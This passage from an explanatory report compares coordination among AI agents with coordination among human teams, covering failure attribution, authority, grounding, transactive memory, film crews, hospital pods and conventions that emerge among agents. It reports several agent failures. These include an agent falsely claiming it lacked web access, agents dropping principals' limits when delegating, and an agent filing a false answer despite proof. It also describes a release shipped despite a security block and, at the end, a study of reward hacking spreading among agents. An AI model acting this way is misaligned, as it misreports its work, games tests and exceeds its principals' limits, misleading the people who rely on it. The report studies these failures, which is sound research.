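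Several of these failures happened after an agent had reported a problem. Some lead agents kept asking a colleague for an item after the colleague had replied that it was unavailable. In teams that gained members, such requests could go around in a loop, and nobody submitted anything. Another agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages from the command line. Its teammates accepted the report and stopped trying.

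Requiring agents to report obstacles would not have prevented either failure, because a report helps only if it is correct and the recipient changes the plan. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent, without being prompted, went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Even agents that noticed a contradiction sometimes did nothing useful about it. An escrow service, which holds a buyer's money until the goods arrive, recorded that two tracking numbers conflicted, then kept the money indefinitely instead of refunding it.

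Lead agents also often submitted their work while still waiting for replies, especially in larger teams. A lead agent cannot reliably distinguish another agent that is still working from one that is stuck. Joint intentions theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agents will eventually reach mutual belief. In a real system, a developer has to decide how long an agent should wait and what it should do when the time is up.

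### Tracing a failure to its cause

To prevent a failure from happening again, someone has to find out what caused it, a task researchers call failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error makes the run fail. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method names that step. Agent accuracy requires only that the named step belong to the agent that made the mistake. If an agent wrote steps 3 and 7 and made the mistake at step 7, a guess of step 3 counts toward agent accuracy but not step accuracy.

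The early benchmark Who&When consists of 184 failed runs from two agent systems that used GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Its creators reported step accuracies of 25.5 percent on one part and 8.8 percent on the other. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which cites these results, warns that the position of the mistake can distort such scores. If most mistakes come early, for example, a method can score fairly well by always naming an early step without reading the record. The paper therefore measures how much a method improves on a guess based only on position.

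In a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, the cause of each failure is known because its creators inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests only on 1,750 runs by teams of agents, because existing methods already score close to the maximum on runs by single agents. Errors seem harder to trace once work passes between agents.

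Planted errors are probably easier to trace than natural ones, which often have no single cause. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out that several errors may compound, and that annotators can't know whether correcting one step would have prevented the failure. In the exchange-rate example, whoever chose the website made a mistake and A then hid it. Correcting either would have improved the report. Under the standard definition, the choice of website is to blame because it came first, but a developer might prevent more failures by making agents like A report such problems.

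*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that the fault sometimes lies in outdated information behind the plan, or in how the plan divided the work, rather than in an agent. If the evidence fits several causes equally well, the book recommends recording the case as unresolved.

Which agents could communicate with each other also matters when assigning blame, because an agent cannot act on a finding that could not reach it. Yet *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) observes that most diagnostic methods use only the record of a run, with no explicit description of these communication links.

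Even a correct diagnosis may change nothing because, as Qi and colleagues note, existing teams mostly cannot use it to reassign roles or change who communicates with whom. Carlini at Anthropic and Lin at Cursor made such changes to their coding teams themselves.

### Who may change the plan

A nurse can put off the breathing exercises for an hour, but only a physician can change the prescription. Agents need similar limits on what each may change. These limits are fairly easy to set when all the agents serve one principal. An orchestrator can reassign part of the task without bargaining, and can ask the person in charge when it lacks the authority to settle a question.

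Clear authority seems to help such teams. In ChatDev, some agents ended discussions without the agreement of the agent playing chief executive. When Cemri and colleagues gave that agent the final say, the success rate on a set of programming tasks rose by 9.4 percentage points. Separately, adding a check of the program against the task's overall goal raised the rate by 15.6 points.

An orchestrator that can change assignments can also change conditions it should leave alone. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often dropped, narrowed or broadened a principal's conditions, including price ceilings and approval requirements, when they delegated work. The agent at the end of the chain may then break a limit it has never seen. Every assignment should therefore include the original wording of the conditions that only the principal may change.

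When agents serve several principals, no agent can simply overrule the others. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, a security agent marked a malicious software package "BLOCK", and the release agent shipped the code anyway. The message had no effect because nothing in the system enforced it. Strauss counted coercion among the ordinary ways to get work back on track, but an agent can coerce another only if someone has given it control over something the other needs.

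What counts as a failure also changes when agents work for different principals. Cemri and colleagues list withholding information as a fault, which makes sense when everyone works for the same person. But an agent negotiating a price should keep its principal's limit secret. Agents with separate principals may also manipulate each other. In a security scenario, one agent had private instructions to cover up which computer an attacker had used. Another agent sent it proof of the true answer, and it still filed the false one. The general in Berlin also hid things to serve his own goal, though his goal was more defensible.

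False claims are also harder to expose across this boundary. In a team with one principal, the developer can let an orchestrator inspect a subagent's files to check whether a document is missing. An agent from another company usually has no such access, so it needs outside evidence to tell a mistake from a lie.

Agents with different principals reached valid agreements in 175 of 180 contract negotiations, but in 73 of those agreements, other terms would have made at least one side better off without hurting the other. An agent can also behave badly and still reach a settlement. In a dispute over a service outage, both sides filed the same figure of $24,000 and passed all ten checks of the outcome, but the vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed confidential information about the cause. Judging a renegotiated plan by its result alone would miss this, so Shekkizhar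 and colleagues recommend assessing each agent against its own principal's instructions.

Rules that the parties accept beforehand can replace some of the bargaining. In sealed-bid auctions, deceptive buyers gained nothing because the sale always went to the highest authorised bid, and nobody had to detect the deception. Companies could likewise agree that no release may go ahead while a "BLOCK" stands. They would also need to agree who can lift a mistaken one.

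## How people coordinate with strangers

People who have never met also rely on rules they accepted beforehand. A surgeon and a nurse on their first shift together both know who makes the incision and who counts the swabs. They lack what long-standing colleagues know about each other, such as who tends to rush, who understands the old equipment and what someone means by "nearly done". Strangers sometimes do badly without that knowledge, but film studios and hospitals put people who barely know one another to work together every day.

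### Checking that a message got through

Two pianists playing a duet have to play the same piece and keep adjusting to each other's tempo. Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in Communication* that the pianists need common ground to start and must keep updating it as they play. In conversation, people do this through grounding, the process by which speaker and listener come to believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes.

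Grounding has two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. Clark and Brennan discuss a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling over the last word. Barbara replies "have a car?" and answers no only after Alan says "yeah". Alan spoke the whole question at the start, but he did not succeed in asking it until Barbara understood it.

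A listener may fail to notice that anyone spoke, notice without hearing the words, hear the words without understanding them, or understand. Barbara understood the first part of a question but heard the end without understanding it, so she asked only about the end.

Clark and Brennan observe that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than treating the absence of complaints as proof. This evidence can be a nod or an "uh huh", steady attention, or a reply that fits. A fitting reply also prevents an endless chain of confirmations, because it shows that the last remark was understood while moving the conversation on. In one exchange, a speaker reads out the book number "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says yes, and the second says thank you.

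Speakers who know little about their listener have to check more. In one experiment, a person describing an abstract figure called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone that invited the listener to say whether the description was enough. Clark and Brennan attribute such tentative phrases to a preference for the least combined effort. It often takes less work overall to offer a rough description and let the listener help than to search alone for a perfect one.

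Strangers start with some common ground, because they usually speak the same language and both expect a question to get an answer. They can build more as they go if they can answer each other quickly.

### Knowing who knows what

Common ground can include knowledge of one another's expertise. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called a group's system for using such knowledge transactive memory, and compared it to a network of computers. The group has to learn who knows what, send new information to the right member, and plan how to find it again. Suppose a new colleague mentions having worked in tax law. The others remember this, forward news of tax rule changes to that person, and ask them first when a tax question comes up, so nobody else has to learn tax law.

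Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) tested whether people acquire this knowledge by training together. *Training People to Work in Groups* (Moreland, Argote and Krishnan, 1998) describes the experiment. Ninety business students in groups of three had to assemble the AM part of a radio by fitting dozens of components onto a circuit board and wiring them together. Half of the groups trained together, while students in the other half trained alone and met their group only at the test.

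All the students saw the same 15-minute demonstration and had up to 30 minutes to practise. A week later, each group had seven minutes to write down the procedure from memory, then up to 30 minutes to build a radio without notes, with cash prizes for the best groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer assembly errors, but were no faster. Extra hands-on practice can hardly explain their advantage, because they had shared one practice radio among three people, while students who trained alone each had their own.

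Two judges watched videotapes of the test and rated how much members specialised in remembering different parts of the job, how smoothly they worked together and how much they trusted one another's knowledge of the radio. Groups that had trained together scored higher on all three. Once the researchers took these scores into account, the type of training no longer predicted the number of errors, which fits the idea that transactive memory produced the benefit. But the judges rated each group while watching it build the radio, so a group may have looked well coordinated just because it made few mistakes.

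A second experiment, with 186 students, tested two other explanations. The groups that trained together may have got past the awkwardness of meeting, or they may have learned how to work in any group. To test these possibilities, the researchers added groups whose members trained alone and then did a team-building exercise, and groups whose members trained together but were reassigned to new groups before the test.

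| Training | Knew one another's radio skills | Recall and errors |
|---|---|---|
| Together, then tested together | yes | best |
| Alone | no | worse |
| Alone, plus a team-building exercise | no | worse |
| Together, then reassigned to new groups | only those of their former partners | worse |

The three weaker kinds of group did not differ from one another. Students in the team-building groups felt more like a group, but this did not improve their radios. Practising building a radio with other people did not help the reassigned students when they worked with new partners. Knowing these particular partners seems to have been what mattered.

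Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that later studies, in laboratories and real workplaces, have consistently linked transactive memory to better performance. Groups can lose transactive memory when people leave. Scientific American's *The Science of Team Success* describes an experiment by Argote and others in which groups of three folded origami birds over six periods. Groups whose members changed produced significantly fewer birds than groups whose members stayed the same. Experience together can also help with unfamiliar work. *Transactive Memory Systems, Learning, and Learning Transfer* found that groups with an existing transactive memory and experience of two related tasks were more likely to grasp the general principles behind those tasks.

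### A shared past and shared norms

The radio experiments compared students who had briefly trained together with students who had almost nothing to replace that shared history. The students trained apart had received the same lesson, but nobody had assigned them roles. They had no professional standards for assembling radios, and a student who did poor work risked little more than missing a prize.

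Strangers who work together usually have a lot in common, even if they have never met. They may know what each role involves, have trained in the same methods and accept the same professional norms about what colleagues owe each other. They may know each other's reputations, or have reason to protect their own. Someone may also be able to penalise them, for example by giving a bad reference or revoking a licence. A team can therefore have many shared norms without a shared history. The reverse is also possible, as when three friends start a restaurant without ever having worked in one.

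It is uncertain how far training can replace time spent working together. Moreland and colleagues took the poor results of the reassigned groups as evidence that general teamwork training is unlikely to succeed. This goes further than the experiment allows, because the students had only practised a task in groups and nobody had taught them teamwork.

Studies of explicit teamwork training are more encouraging. Ellis and colleagues tested it with 65 four-person teams on a military-style command simulator, and Scientific American reports that 30 minutes of individual training significantly improved people's knowledge of teamwork. *The effects of team-skills training on transactive memory and performance* (Prichard and Ashleigh, 2007) compared 16 teams of three. Teams trained in skills such as setting goals and allocating roles developed better transactive memory and performed better. Some of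 the skills strangers need may therefore carry over from one team to another. However, 16 teams is a small sample, and members who train as a team also learn about one another.

### Roles on a film set

A film crew forms for one production and then disbands. In *Gaffers, gofers, and grips*, Bechky (2006) argues that a structured system of roles outlasts each production, and so disputes the common view that such organisations are unstable. The gaffer runs the lighting, the grips rig and move equipment, and the gofers run errands. Someone who has worked as a grip on one film knows roughly what to do on the next, and the gaffer there knows what to expect from a grip.

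The norms for each role give strangers a starting point, but crew members still have to settle the details on each set. Bechky found that they taught and negotiated these details through enthusiastic thanks, polite reprimands and jokes about one another's roles. If a newcomer moves a lamp that belongs to another department, for example, a joke can teach the boundary without starting a quarrel. This is articulation work in Strauss's sense, since the crew keeps negotiating who does what while the work goes on.

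Two features of the industry support this. People build careers by moving from one production company to another, so they carry their knowledge of the roles with them. Bechky also calls a film set a temporary "total institution", the sociological term for places such as ships and monasteries where people live largely cut off from ordinary life. A crew that spends long days together has many chances to notice and correct a mistake.

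But members of a film crew are not always strangers. Cattani, Ferriani and colleagues (2011), in *Project-Based Organizing and Strategic Management*, point out that temporary projects often draw on networks of people who have worked together before, sometimes many times. These people can already trust one another and know one another's abilities. Strangers rely on conventions built into training, equipment and roles, and a replacement who knows the same conventions can usually step in. Bechky's study explains how roles help a crew work together, but it does not measure whether a crew of complete strangers makes a film as well as one whose members have worked together.

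### Trusting people before they have earned it

A temporary group has no time to build trust slowly. In a 1996 chapter, Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer proposed that its members rely on "swift trust". They judge a newcomer by role, profession or the person who did the hiring, so a camera operator assumes that the electrician can wire a lamp without asking for proof. They act as though trust already existed while watching for signs that it was misplaced.

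Swift trust depends heavily on conditions outside the group. It is reasonable to trust an unknown electrician if electricians have to qualify and if one who does unsafe work will struggle to find another job. In a small industry, people also expect to meet again, which gives them a reason to behave well on a project that lasts only a month.

The chapter presents a theory rather than measurements, but the radio experiments are at least consistent with it. Students who trained apart had no qualifications or reputations to go by, and the judges saw less trust in one another's expertise among them than among students who trained together. Knowing someone's role also gives people only some of the information they need. A nurse may trust an unfamiliar doctor's competence because of the doctor's role, but still not feel safe interrupting with a question.

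### A hospital where roles were not enough

In *Team Scaffolds*, Valentine and Edmondson (2015) studied the emergency department of a hospital they call City Hospital, before and after a redesign. The staff were nurses, residents (junior doctors) and attendings (senior doctors), all with well-defined roles and long training. When a patient arrived, someone put the chart on a counter. Any free nurse picked it up, did the first part of the work and put it back. Any free resident then picked it up and did the next part, followed by any free attending.

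This system saved people from waiting for a particular colleague. But the three people treating a patient often needed to discuss the case, and they might not know who the others were or where to find them. A doctor could share six patients with six different nurses. One nurse recalled having to cross the department and timidly ask for a doctor's attention. Valentine and Edmondson warn that such memories may be biased, because they did most of the interviews after the change, but the department's records also showed poor results. Patients stayed more than eight hours on average, and a tenth left without being seen.

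The redesign split the department into four pods. Each had its own beds, supplies and computers, and a staff of one attending, one or two residents and usually three nurses. Managers assigned people to pods more or less at random for each shift. Because the shifts were staggered, the entire staff of a pod could change within five hours. New patients went to the pods in turn, and each pod's staff shared responsibility for its patients.

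A team scaffold, as Valentine and Edmondson call it, consists of a clear boundary, a set of roles inside it and shared responsibility for a whole job. In their study, a counter around the workspace formed part of the boundary, so a nurse could look up and see which doctor to ask. Colleagues sometimes introduced themselves only after working together for an hour.

Joint responsibility changed the order in which people worked. If a doctor needed only a blood pressure reading to discharge a patient, a nurse would spend two minutes taking it before starting a 10- or 15-minute task, because the discharge freed a bed for the whole pod. Staff also reported their progress aloud, took over one another's tasks and complained when something was late.

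The researchers used 18 months of patient records to measure the effect.

| Daily average | Before pods | With pods |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 251 | 321 |
| Nurses and doctors on duty | 75 | 81 |
| Colleagues with whom each person shared patients | 17.1 | 12.8 |
| Patients shared with each of those colleagues | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Hours a patient spent in the department | 8.3 | 5.3 |

Valentine and Edmondson estimated that the pods cut the average stay by about three hours, or nearly 40 percent, after allowing for earlier trends, extra staff and other differences. The drop in the number of colleagues accounted for 38 percent of this effect. They found no significant change in the quality of care; deaths in the department, for example, went from 0.11 to 0.09 percent of patients.

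The pods may not explain all of the improvement. Before introducing them, the hospital standardised nursing assessments, laboratory tests and discharge paperwork. It also added computer alerts for patients who had waited too long, and trained all staff in a pilot pod. No comparison department made those changes without pods. City Hospital had also performed unusually badly beforehand, which left it a lot of room to improve.

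Pods also had drawbacks. Staff could see how many patients each pod still had, and began competing in what they called the "Pod Wars". Some nurses said that people had become less willing to help outside their own pod, and senior doctors lost touch with one another. The design may also suit emergency care better than other work. Valentine and Edmondson cite research on product development, where putting engineers and designers in joint teams was only moderately associated with faster work, and was not associated with meeting goals. Unlike nurses and doctors, whose division of labour is settled, product developers have to combine their knowledge to decide what to make.

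The staff were not complete strangers either. They worked an average of 160 of the study's 503 days. If shifts had fallen at random, two people with average attendance would have been on duty together on about 50 days and treated the same patient on about eight. That is enough to recognise a face and perhaps learn a habit or two. The redesign gave people with the same roles and training fewer partners at a time and a reason to care about the same patients, but it did not give them more shared history.

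### Teams hired online for a single job

Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tried to assemble this kind of structure on demand with flash teams, which they introduced in *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014). A flash team consists of paid freelancers recruited online, such as designers, programmers and animators. The person who sets up the team divides the project into a sequence of linked tasks, specifying the expertise each needs and what it must pass to the next. Software called Foundry then manages the hand-offs. In design prototyping, for instance, a designer's drawings go to a developer, who turns them into something people can try.

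Retelny and colleagues used flash teams to make prototypes, online course material and short animations, and report that these teams needed half the working time of self-managed teams. This suggests that a prepared division of labour can spare strangers much of the effort of inventing one. Because the comparison is between two ways of organising the work, it does not establish that strangers can match an experienced team.

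A fixed sequence suits work whose steps are known in advance. In *Flash Organizations* (2017), Valentine, Retelny and colleagues addressed open-ended projects, where the plan has to change along the way. They organized freelancers into roles, teams and a hierarchy, using film crews as one model. The roles did not depend on who filled them, so a project could bring in a new person partway through. Members could also propose changes to the tasks or the structure, and others reviewed these changes before they took effect, as programmers do with a shared codebase.

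These organisations designed products, developed software and produced a game. Their success shows that people who meet online can carry out complex work when they have roles and a way to revise the plan. The researchers did not give the same projects to established companies, so the results do not show how much better or worse an experienced team would have done. The freelancers also had skills and a reason to be reliable that did not come from the software. They had learned their trades elsewhere, and online labour markets generally display ratings, so a worker who lets a client down may lose a good one.

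### Where strangers did worse

The studies differ in what they compared, so their results do not contradict one another.

| Workers | What they shared | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students trained apart | a lesson in the task | students trained together | more errors, poorer recall, same speed |
| Emergency staff before the redesign | roles, training, professional norms, an employer | similar staff in pods | patients stayed about three hours longer |
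| Flash teams | trades, roles, a planned sequence of tasks | self-managed teams | half the working time |
| Film crews | roles, careers in one industry, correction on set | no measured comparison | roles carried over between productions |

Only the radio experiments isolate the effect of a shared past, and strangers did worse in them. But those strangers had few norms to rely on. The emergency staff had many, yet they coordinated poorly until the hospital also told them whom to work with and what they were jointly responsible for. Shared norms can therefore make a shared past less necessary, but they are not sufficient on their own.

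None of these studies measures how much a shared past adds once a team has both norms and a good structure. Moreland and colleagues cite evidence that work groups often improve as their members get to know each other, so a shared past probably adds something. A hospital with pods could measure the effect by keeping the same staff together in half of the pods for a few months, changing the staff in the other half every shift, and comparing how long patients stay and how many errors the staff make.

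## What AI agents share in place of a common history

Agents that start a job together may each begin with an empty context and no shared past, but they are not strangers in the way the separately trained students were. Two copies of one model have had the same training, so they know the same facts, write in similar styles and will often read a vague instruction the same way. Film crews work together with much less in common. Agents built on different models share less, but they too learned from large amounts of human writing and know what a code reviewer or an accountant is supposed to do.

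One copy of a model can't tell what another has read that day, what it has decided or what its user asked for. Both agents in each CooperBench pair ran on the same model, but the agents in one pair still contradicted each other over whether a function should ignore capitalization. Shared training can replace some of what colleagues learn about one another over the years, such as how they tend to phrase things, but not information about the current job.

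### Two copies in a maze

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested how well 32 models worked with copies of themselves. Each agent received a text map of a six-by-six maze with about half of the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move but received no instructions on how to describe a square. For comparison, the researchers gave both maps to a single agent.

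Nearly every model did worse working with a copy of itself than working alone. In one failed run, two copies of Grok 3 gave positions as pairs of numbers, but one put the row first and the other read the column first. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order, so nothing revealed the mismatch. Both conventions are common and the model evidently knew both, but having the same training did not make the two copies choose the same one.

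Two copies of the same model had 40 percent lower odds of disagreeing than two different models, after controlling for the models' strength. This may not always be an advantage, because agents with the same blind spots have less to disagree about.

When the agents ran on different models, their score depended on which model sent the first message. The researchers scored each run by the fraction of the distance to the goal that the agents covered. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. The opening message from o3 that the researchers examined contained a coordinate system, a description of its map and a request for the missing squares. When GPT-4.1 mini started, o3 partly copied its looser style.

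Two weak agents also did much better when o3 wrote only the opening message and they finished the maze without it. When it wrote that message, o3 had seen only half the map, so it could not have given them the route. Bringing o3 in after two weak agents had talked for a while helped less. In Clark and Brennan's terms, o3 did much of the grounding at the start, and the weak agents only had to maintain it. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may set up a shared vocabulary without help.

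### Mistakes that agents have in common

Similar training helps when any answer will do as long as all the agents give the same one, as with a coordinate system or a date format. It is a risk when only one answer is right and the agents are supposed to catch one another's mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer to a question. This was more common among models with shared characteristics and among more accurate models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 have no publicly known connection, yet they gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Using models from different companies therefore does not guarantee independent answers.

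Voting is less reliable when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but counting votes could not show which one.

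Agents' confidence may not help detect shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. There were six questions that all four models got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both tended to repeat it when asked again. The sample is small, and for at least one pair of models the overlap could be due to chance.

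A team that wants an independent check should give the checker different evidence as well as a different model. One agent might read a company's annual report while another reads the regulator's files, or an agent might run a program that the others have only read. Different evidence can produce useful disagreement even between copies of the same model. Changing only the model may not be enough, because both models may make the same mistake if they read the same misleading paragraph.

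### Partners who learned separately

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that agents will increasingly meet in shared codebases and markets, often without any prior agreement between their developers.

Researchers studied this problem long before language models. In 2010, Peter Stone and colleagues challenged the field to build an agent that could work well with teammates it had never met, on tasks to which all of them could contribute. They called this ad hoc teamwork, which *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) defines as cooperating without earlier joint training or an agreed way of communicating. For example, a robot that joins an unfamiliar football team has to work out during the match which teammates pass and which prefer to shoot.

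Zero-shot coordination is stricter, because the partners have no time to learn about each other. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe self-driving cars from different companies that meet in a new traffic situation. The companies can't agree on what each car will do there, but they might agree on a general training method, so the question is which method to choose.

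Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they score a point only if they pull the same one. All ten levers look alike, so the players can only guess, and they match one time in ten.

Now suppose one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1. Developers often train an agent by self-play, in which it plays with itself until it finds a strategy that scores well. Such an agent learns to pull one of the nine better levers and always scores 1 in training. Another developer's agent, trained the same way, may learn to pull a different one.

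| Lever | Score with itself | Average score with a separately trained partner using the same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One of the nine that pay 1 | 1.00 | 1/9 × 1 = 0.11 |
| The one that pays 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The lever with the lowest reward is the best choice because it is the only one that both players can distinguish from the rest. An agent trained through self-play never chooses it, since it can get a higher reward by coordinating with itself on another lever.

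Other-Play changes what the agent tries to maximise. If J is the expected score and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, the two methods are:

- Self-play: maximise J(π₁, π₂).
- Other-Play: maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every φ.

Each φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that pay the same. If the strategy is to pull lever 4, a random relabelling moves the partner to any of the nine equal levers, so the average score is 0.11. No relabelling can move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever pays 0.9. Other-Play would choose that lever even if it paid only 0.12.

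Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on a limited number of hints. Agents trained by self-play scored 24.0 with themselves but only 2.5 on average with agents trained separately in the same way. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

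Other-Play, which shuffled the colours during training, raised the score with separately trained partners to 15.3. Training agents to predict whether each of their cards was playable raised it to 17.7 without Other-Play, and combining the two methods raised it to 22.1. Twenty members of a board game club then averaged 15.8 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.2 with a self-play agent.

Other-Play cannot settle every tie, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Suppose two players choose between two identical levers twice, and happen to match the first time. They could then both repeat their choice or both switch. Either rule works if both players follow it, and relabelling the levers gives them no reason to prefer one rule. Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaking rule and proved that it solves the problem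 as formally stated. But they concluded that the formal problem fails to capture the aim of zero-shot coordination, which is to avoid the need for arbitrary choices that the players must share.

### What stands out to a language model

Language models have a big advantage over players facing identical levers, because most of their options have names. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people can often coordinate on whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which two players win only if they choose the same number out of 100. Random guessing would succeed one time in a hundred, but players do better if both think the same number is special. Copies of one model probably have similar ideas of what is special, but different models may not, and the paper warns that they can then fail to coordinate even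 if each is competent.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports such a failure. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2 were playing a small version of Hanabi with one life. GPT held two 1s. One was playable, and the other was useless because the same card was already on the table. GPT had already received a hint about the useless card. Gemini then hinted "1", which pointed to both cards, and expected GPT to play the one that had not been hinted before. GPT assumed that players only give hints about useful cards, decided that both were playable, and played the useless one.

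The convention GPT relied on is common among experienced human players, but GPT was wrong to play as if Gemini used it too. People in a new workplace make the same mistake with customs from their last one, but a colleague usually corrects them. Neither agent could ask the other about the convention, because Hanabi players can communicate only through hints.

### Conventions that form among agents

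According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), the philosopher David Lewis described a convention as a regularity that solves a coordination problem and then sustains itself. For example, once everyone drives on the left, each driver has a reason to keep doing so.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether agents could develop a convention themselves. The researchers tested four models, running each in groups of 24 copies. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a shuffled list of ten. They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions and did not know that it belonged to a group. With three of the models, the whole group settled on one letter within about 15 rounds, and the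 fourth took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Individual agents sometimes already preferred the letter that won, but a preference could also develop through their interactions. In one test with only the letters Q and M, agents with no memory of earlier interactions chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. By the third interaction they chose it 56.3 percent of the time, because they reacted differently to mirror-image experiences. After one pattern of two failed attempts they chose M 85 percent of the time, but after the same pattern with the letters reversed they chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Differences like this grew until the group favoured M. A developer who tests one agent alone may therefore miss a preference that a group of agents will develop. According to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent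 systems* (2025), interaction can also override preferences that individual agents had.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a letter other than the group's. In human experiments, a committed minority of about 25 percent could overturn a convention. Among agents, the share needed ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used.

Researchers disagree about how much negotiation these experiments involve. Some have argued that models may simply reproduce naming experiments described in their training data. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with 12 small open-weight models. With five of the models, agents matched in all of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. When each agent got its own shuffled list,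 these groups still settled on the same name, but needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. The agents evidently already shared a preference for that name, and the fixed order had made agreement even easier.

A shared preference helps agents coordinate because a team that agrees at once saves time, but it can be fragile. The model Phi-3 formed a convention in 90 percent of runs when its persona description was a sentence and in none when the same description was a table.

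Mixed teams tend to adopt the habits of their strongest model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) put large, medium and small models from the same family in one group and filled each agent's memory with a meaningless label belonging to its model. In all seven families, the group most often ended up using the strongest model's label. In contests between two models of a family, the larger model's label won 67 to 83 percent of the time. Three models of similar size from different families won 39, 36 and 25 percent of their contests, close to an even split.

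Minegishi and colleagues attribute the strong models' influence to a tendency to repeat whatever is most common in their memory. Accuracy does not explain it, because no label was better than any other. This influence may be convenient when a team needs a common file format, but a strong model could spread a bad habit just as easily.

### Telling agents about common ground

People can learn to work with strangers, so developers might try to teach agents the same skills. Chen and colleagues did this in CollabSim (June 2026), which includes three tasks besides the trading game, Shape Factory. In DayTrader, agents repeatedly choose between a private investment that is certain to double and a group investment that earns more in total but whose returns are shared equally. In Hidden Profile, three agents choose between candidates, but each agent has only some of the facts that favour the best one.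 In the Map Task, one agent has a map showing a route and must guide another agent in drawing it on a map that shows only landmarks.

The table gives each task's main result under standard conditions. The number before each arrow is for agents with an ordinary persona, and the number after it is for agents given the theory-based instructions on common ground.

| Task and measure | Llama 4 | Qwen 3.6 | GPT-5.5 | Claude 4.6 |
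|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape Factory, average earnings | 173 → 195 | 173 → 168 | 335 → 335 | 285 → 305 |
| DayTrader, average earnings | 5,267 → 3,873 | 3,850 → 5,453 | 2,803 → 2,737 | 3,436 → 5,143 |
| Hidden Profile, correct votes | 0% → 0% | 67% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Map Task, route accuracy | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.32 | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.45 → 0.72 |

Results were better with the instructions in six of the 16 cases, worse in six and unchanged in four. Claude gained the most. In DayTrader, its agents went from never choosing the group investment to choosing it 83 percent of the time. With nine agents, their average earnings rose from 3,252 to 15,005. GPT-5.5 almost never chose the group investment with either set of instructions.

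Common ground does not always lead to cooperation. In one DayTrader run, the agents told one another that they all preferred private investments because the group investment seemed too risky. They understood one another, but they all earned less. In Hidden Profile, some agents took the theory as advice to be polite, and they agreed before they had drawn out the scattered facts.

The individual changes are weak evidence, because with three voters a fall from 67 percent to zero can mean that only two agents voted differently. Chen and colleagues' percentages in Hidden Profile are all multiples of a third, as they would be if each condition was run once. The overall pattern is more informative than any single result, and it gives no sign that the theory helps in general.

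Letting agents see each other's work had a larger effect in the Map Task. When the guide could watch the drawing, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.98 without any theory. Llama and Claude also improved, although Qwen with an ordinary persona did worse. Like the Underground staff, the guide could see what its colleague was doing, so it could correct a wrong line at once, whereas agents with the theory had to remember to ask.

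### How a team comes to accept cheating

Agents can also pick up a bad norm from one another very quickly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test. The 17 experiments covered about 20,000 agents, most running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

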